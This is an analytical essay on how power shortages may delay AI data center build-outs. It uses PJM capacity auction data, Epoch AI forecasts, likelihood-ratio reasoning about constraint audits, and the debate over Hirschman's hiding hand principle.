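Each PJM capacity auction sets what power plants will earn for being available in a particular future year. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) gives the price as $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and about $270 for the next. The price has since stayed above $320, and yearly payments rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. These higher prices did not quickly bring PJM plenty of new supply. Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor linked nearly half of all charges in the last four auctions to data centers.

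The response from builders was small. In the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, PJM (2026) bought only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones, about enough for four sites of 131 MW. Its forecast of peak demand had grown by roughly 2,000 MW since the previous auction. PJM bought 3,733 MW more in total than in that auction, but most of the increase came from existing plants, including some that had skipped it and others that PJM now rated as more reliable. It still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who said the system was failing to bring in either new plants or flexible demand.

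The auction is an imperfect test of how much supply high prices can attract. FERC had approved a price cap of $325 to protect customers, so nobody knows how much supply a higher price would have attracted. Owners also had less than two years to build new plants before June 2028, while Newkirk and colleagues allow four years for a gas plant. The 525 MW also excludes off-grid power plants, the kind of supply xAI used, because their developers don't sell the output in the auction.

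The cap also exposes a gap in Epoch AI's argument. AI companies could easily pay several times the current capacity price, but households pay it too, without revenue from chips to cover it. The Energy News Beat reported that in June 2025 New Jersey's utility board called capacity prices the main cause of increases of $23 to $28 in monthly household bills. Governors in PJM's region backed the cap, so AI companies in this market can't simply bid the price up until new supply appears.

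Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, give another reason high prices may not bring enough supply. Building a plant is slow and hard to reverse, and each new plant lowers the price that existing plants receive. Suppose an owner with 10 GW earns $50 per megawatt-hour, or $500,000 an hour. If adding 1 GW lowers the price to $45, the owner earns $495,000 an hour from 11 GW, and would be better off not building even if the new plant were free.

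In Crosier and colleagues' model, fitted to Texas data, the owner often stops investing while data center demand is still growing. But the model assumes that one investor owns all the power plants, and they leave competition between owners to later work. A newcomer with no existing plants would gain from the extra gigawatt in the example, and so would an AI company, which wants the electricity more than the revenue from selling it. The effect therefore explains caution among established power companies better than it explains a national shortage.

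PJM planned to cover its shortfall with a special purchase of new capacity, at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt per day under contracts of up to 15 years. FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, mainly because of disputes over who should pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The new plants would have to be in service by the year starting in June 2032, so even at 70% above the capped price, sellers would have almost six years to deliver.

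By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of the planned 6,800 MW, as Howland reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Much of the missing demand may have come from projects that developers never intended to build, in which case the shortage was partly a product of inflated forecasts. Or developers may have given up or gone elsewhere because PJM could not supply them, which would support the sceptics. The revised total is consistent with both explanations, and only a record of what happened to each project could distinguish between them.

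### The forecast one year later

The evidence from 2026 supports Epoch AI on cost. The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose 50% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from about 7.6 to 11.5 cents per kWh, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). With chips at ten times the cost of power, an increase of that size adds less than 5% to the combined bill. The cost of capacity tripled but makes up only about a sixth of the total cost of power. Companies kept building the largest sites rapidly, as one would expect if they cared far more about speed than about the price of electricity.

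The forecast about delays is harder to judge. All five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026 missed the month Epoch had predicted, but by the end of November none was more than about eight months behind. The satellite records don't show how much of the lost time was due to power. Sites already under construction in 2025 had usually arranged their power supply before the forecast about delays was made, and projects that began after December 2025 are too recent to be years late.

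Individual sites have already waited longer. A shortage of grid capacity has delayed the two buildings in Santa Clara by years, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power at Stargate's New Mexico site before 2029, at least a year and a half after Oracle's date. These cases don't refute a forecast about the national build-out, which can continue at other sites, but they do mean that not every developer can rely on it. "Months" is a fair description so far for companies that can buy turbines or move to another state, but a developer who has to wait for new plants on PJM's grid may wait until 2032.

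## How much a constraint audit should change a forecast

An audit of local power would have correctly predicted the empty buildings in Santa Clara but wrongly predicted failure at xAI's first site in Memphis. A shortage on paper is therefore evidence that a company will miss its target, but not proof. The more often auditors object to targets that companies go on to meet, the weaker that evidence is.

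### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. For an audit, it is the share of missed targets that drew an objection divided by the share of met targets that drew one. Multiplying the odds of a miss before the audit by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

In this invented example, companies set 200 targets and miss 100 of them. Auditors object to 80 of the missed targets and 60 of the met ones, so 80 of their 140 objections, or 57%, are right. An objection should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of a miss from 50% to only 57%. If the auditors had objected to just 20 of the met targets, 80 of their 100 objections would have been right, and an objection would raise the estimate to 80%.

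| Auditor | Objects to missed targets | Objects to met targets | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a miss after an objection | Chance of a miss after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselective | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 33% |
| Selective | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |

Both auditors catch the same share of misses and differ only in how often they raise false alarms. An approval from the unselective auditor moves the estimate by 17 points, compared with 7 for an objection.

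The starting odds are rarely even. Sightline Climate's figures for 2025 suggest that about 36% of large projects were late or had their dates changed. Starting from that rate, an objection from the unselective auditor raises the estimate to 43%, and one from the selective auditor raises it to 69%.

A second objection adds as much as the first only if it rests on separate evidence. Two independent objections from selective auditors would raise even odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both auditors relied on the same published wait times for turbines, the second objection should change the forecast less.

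### Why nobody knows the real rates

Measuring these rates would require a random sample of dated targets, an audit of each one before its deadline, and a record of what happened. Nobody has done this. People usually audit targets that already look doubtful, and most of the sceptical forecasts from 2024 and 2025 are about 2030.

The cases people remember are a poor guide to how often sceptics are right. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015), a study of large infrastructure projects, warns against "sampling on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by how they turned out. A researcher who studies only successful entrepreneurs may find that nearly all were optimists, but many failed entrepreneurs may have been optimists too. Colossus is weak evidence about sceptics for the same reason. Suppose sceptics object to 100 targets and are right about 70.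 If people remember half of the 30 mistakes and a tenth of the 70 successes, they will recall 15 mistakes and 7 successes, and conclude that sceptics are usually wrong. The bias can also favour sceptics, since an empty data center makes the news more easily than one that opened on time.

Inflated targets make sceptics look better than they are. If companies missed 90% of their announced dates, someone who objected to every date would be right 90% of the time. But the objections would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would be just as common for dates that were met as for dates that were missed. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think that planners often understate difficulties deliberately, to beat other projects to funding, though some also deceive themselves. Data center developers compete for investors and tenants, so they have a similar reason to announce early dates.

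Planners can also hide a missed target by changing the baseline. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) reports that the organisers of the London 2012 Olympics revised their budget, which made a large cost overrun look like a small saving. A developer who quietly moves an opening date does the same with a schedule, and anyone who checks only the latest date will count the project as on time.

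Public complaints from AI companies are weak evidence too. Epoch AI accepts that these companies have real trouble getting power, but notes that they have an incentive to push for cheaper power. They would probably complain about the supply even if they could afford a more expensive source.

### Turning an objection into a delay

The chance of a miss treats a site that opens a week late the same as one that opens three years late. A forecast of AI progress needs the length of the delay as well. If capacity doubles every d months, a delay of t months leaves this share of the planned capacity on the target date:

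2^(−t ÷ d)

Epoch AI found a ten-month doubling time for single-site power. At that rate, a plan for 10 GW will reach 6.6 GW by the target date if it slips by 6 months, and 1.9 GW if it slips by 24 months. The same delay causes a larger loss at the seven-month doubling time for computing capacity, and a smaller one at the 13-month doubling time that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the power needs of leading systems.

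| Delay | Share left if capacity doubles every 7 months | Every 10 months | Every 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 66% | 73% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% | 53% |
| 24 months | 9% | 19% | 28% |

The same formula converts a shortage into a delay. If supply and the plan both double every ten months, an auditor who finds only half of the required power should infer a delay of ten months. Finding 80% of it implies a delay of about three months. Even a 50% shortage may therefore delay a scenario by less than a year rather than rule it out.

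The table combines the delay with the invented audit rates to show the average share of planned capacity on the target date, assuming that capacity doubles every ten months and that every miss lasts either 6 or 24 months.

| State of the evidence | Chance of a miss | Average share if a miss lasts 6 months | If a miss lasts 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50% | 83% | 59% |
| Unselective auditor objects | 57% | 81% | 54% |
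| Selective auditor objects | 80% | 73% | 35% |

Mistaking a 6-month delay for a 24-month one changes the forecast much more than misjudging how reliable the auditor is. Sceptics who say only that a plan is "unrealistic" therefore leave out the more useful number, the length of the delay.

The calculation assumes that the whole schedule moves back and growth then continues at the old rate. Capacity could catch up if chips have piled up in storage and owners can switch them on as soon as the power arrives. It could fall further behind if the same shortage slows every later site.

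### What makes an audit stronger or weaker

An objection is strongest when builders have no substitute they could install in time. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 5 GW of data center demand at each of six locations. At one, Childress, if new gas plants were allowed only at existing plant sites, adding generation and storage would cost $3.15 billion a year and still leave some demand unserved. Allowing a gas plant beside the data center would serve all of it for $0.64 billion a year, with no new transmission. An auditor who left out that option would have found a shortage that even $3 billion a year could not fix. However, these costs don't show whether the turbines would arrive in time. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier research that casts doubt on whether small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants can overcome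 their supply-chain problems in time for near-term AI demand. An audit for 2028 can probably ignore them, but an audit for 2035 should not, because Epoch AI thinks geothermal plants could plausibly add 40 GW by then.

Lead times set by custom are less reliable than those set by physics or manufacturing. Part of the wait for a grid connection exists because planners assume that a data center always needs its full power, even in a rare emergency. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) traces this assumption to a lack of data about how flexible large computing sites can be. In the paper's experiments, AI clusters reduced their power use while continuing normal work, so some sites could perhaps connect before the utility builds anything new. But customs can be slow to change. PJM's proposed fast study will probably not give developers results until late 2028, so for a site due in 2027 the old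 rules are as much of an obstacle as a missing transformer.

A shortage of a cheap input should be easier to overcome, because buyers can pay several times the usual price. Power fits this pattern. Memory is a useful test because it made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, so a 50% rise in its price would add more than 30% to the component bill. Memory did limit chip production that year, as its high cost share would suggest, but some buyers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines instead of giving up. The lack of factories seems to have mattered more than memory's share of the cost.

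An objection is weaker where AI companies can outbid other buyers, as they could for logic wafers in 2025. Any audit depends on an assumption about how much of the supply a company can obtain this way. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* states that, for training spread over several sites, a company could gather 10% to 40% of the existing supply of chips and data center power. The top of that range is four times the bottom, so if the needs of the largest training run double every ten months and supply stays fixed, choosing 40% over 10% delays the shortage by 20 months. If an audit leaves this assumption unstated, its forecast is hard to trust, even if its other figures are careful.

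The size of the order relative to the whole market also matters. The global turbine shortage would have been weak evidence against xAI's first site, because one determined customer could still find enough turbines to rent.

### From 100 MW to 100 GW

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy planned to produce about 42 GW of gas turbines between them in 2026. The 140 MW that xAI needed is 0.3% of that, 10 GW is about a quarter, and 100 GW is nearly two and a half years of their combined output. A company's success in getting around the queue for 100 MW doesn't show that it could do the same for 100 GW, because its own orders would then make up most of the queue.

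Some lessons from small sites carry over. Developers handle land, local permits and gas pipelines site by site, so one who has solved those problems at ten sites may solve them at a hundred. But turbines, memory and advanced chips come from shared markets, where each additional site makes the next one harder to supply.

Splitting a training run between sites helps only with local problems. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread across sites linked by 4,800 km of fibre optic cable. No single place would have to supply all the power, but the run would still need about 3.7 million chips, with roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips in use when Epoch AI wrote the report.

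The most explicit argument that delays grow with size comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. It estimates which constraint matters most at different levels of investment by one AI company:

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
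| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrade of a chip plant | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip plant | 4–5 years |

Between $30 million and $300 billion, the lead time grows by four to five years, or about a year for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI expects investors to spend in stages and wait for results at each one, so the delays accumulate. OpenAI's computing stock was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates around 2035 with longer lead times.

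Early evidence suggests the gigawatt row is somewhat too slow. Three sites have reached 1 GW about 16 months to two and a half years after construction began. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Hyperion to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but more recently projected that the site would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would require far more than 1.5 GW. The last row is untested because no company has yet had to wait for a new plant built mainly to supply its own AI chips. American chip plants took about two and a half years to construct between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits.

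Several companies have gone from 100 MW to 1 GW, so the record supports forecasting that step. It provides much less evidence about 10 GW and almost none about 100 GW. SpaceX's plan for about 13 GW in 2027 will be the next useful test, though the plan covers more than one site.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on the warning in it. IFP forecast that most new AI data centers would go abroad. If developers follow its advice to generate power on site and so stay in the United States, that forecast will look wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

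A forecaster can separately estimate how late the build-out would be if nobody changed course and how likely it is that somebody will. An audit addresses only the first estimate. Sceptics also shouldn't get credit for every solution that follows a warning. If a turbine maker quotes a five-year wait, a developer has reason enough to look for another supplier, whether or not anyone has published an audit.

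Warnings can also make shortages worse, if they prompt buyers to order early or apply in several places.

Solving one shortage often exposes another, as when memory replaced packaging as the main limit on AI chips in 2025. Suppose a site's grid power will be 12 months late and its memory 9 months late. If the developer finds another source of power, the site still opens 9 months late. The objection about power was wrong, but dropping it makes the forecast opening date only 3 months earlier.

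A plan with many inputs can be fragile even when each one looks fairly safe. If a site needs five inputs, and each has an independent 10% chance of arriving late, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be late. The real figure could be lower because the delays may not be independent, since a company with enough money to find turbines can often find chips too. A sceptic who names a new bottleneck after every failed objection should still get a new score for each dated claim and keep the old ones.

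### The hiding hand

Auditors can list only the solutions they know about. In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people generally underestimate their ability to find new ones. His main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, which got about 85% of its raw material from local bamboo. In the mill's seventh year, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and new shoots would take years to grow. The managers imported pulp, set up a network to collect bamboo from villages across the region, cut other timber and began testing faster-growing plants.

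Hirschman thought that planners who had foreseen the trouble would never have built the mill, because they would not have foreseen the solutions. Their ignorance of the difficulties made up for their lack of confidence, as if a hand had hidden the obstacles. A constraint auditor is in much the same position as another group Hirschman considered, planners who see the obstacles clearly but underrate their own ingenuity, and so think the difficulties are larger than they are.

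Hirschman called it "silly" to expect a substitute for every missing resource, and warned that people who rely on ignorance to get started will begin more projects that fail.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested the idea on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries. If Hirschman had described the typical case, benefits would have exceeded forecasts by more than costs did. On average, costs were 39% higher than planned and benefits 10% lower. Only 327 projects had data on both, and in 78% of those the benefits did not make up for the costs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call this the malevolent hiding hand, an extreme form of the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Cost overruns showed no clear change between 1927 and 2011, so planners did not seem to be learning.

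Lepenies (2018) objected that large statistical samples were the wrong way to judge a qualitative idea. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, argued that narrow measures of cost and benefit miss a project's unintended effects and its managers' problem-solving. Ika also found that Hirschman's pattern prevailed among 161 World Bank projects. Flyvbjerg replied that Ika had relied on supervisors' memories of their own projects. They used a seven-point scale on which four scores counted as success and three as failure, so random answers would have made 57% of the projects look successful. Flyvbjerg also pointed out that the Karnaphuli mill itself later failed.

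A later test favoured Hirschman. *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) compared the expected and actual economic value of 43 dams. It found the benevolent pattern in 33% and the malevolent one in 21%, with gains of $11.3 billion against losses of $2.3 billion. The sample is small, and the gap between the two percentages is about five dams. But dams can run for decades, so this measure may be fairer to them than the first-year benefits that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein used.

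The researchers mostly dispute whether difficult projects turn out to be worth their cost, and disagree much less about whether projects are harder than planned. Even in the dam study, 23 of the 43 projects went more than 10% over budget. The hiding hand is therefore a poor reason to expect data centers to open on time or on budget. It is a better reason to doubt claims of impossibility. But these studies can't show how often a shortage stops a project completely, because a project's benefits can be measured only after it opens.

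### The best cases for more trust and for less

Epoch AI has published strong arguments on both sides, and the researcher Yafah Edelman worked on both. The case for trusting audits more is that easy responses run out as the build-out grows. A company can rent chips, then buy them, then put up a building, but eventually it needs new factories, and more money can't speed up their construction by much. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data also show that planners have underestimated difficulties for decades. On this view, past objections failed while AI companies could still take spare supply from other industries, so those failures are weak evidence about future objections.

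In the December 2025 article on American power, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argue for trusting audits less. They say electricity specialists formed their expectations during the decades of flat demand. The AI boom was only three years old, so the lack of a tested solution showed little about what companies could do. They also think auditors are wrong to judge each source of power alone. A conventional solar project might wait five to seven years for a grid connection, but a data center that has its own solar panels and agrees to cut its demand at peak times might have power in two.

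The two positions are partly compatible, because one covers everything a company needs to expand its computing and the other covers American power until 2030. The audit of power alone gives less reason to change a forecast, since power has more substitutes and costs much less than chips. The argument about lead times is stronger for chip plants, but the size of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time, though it considers only four months plausible. As a rough illustration, growing from 1 GW to 100 GW takes two tenfold steps, which would add 8 months at four months a step or 24 months at a year a step. If capacity doubles every ten months, the shorter delay leaves 57% of the planned capacity on the target date and the longer one leaves 19%.
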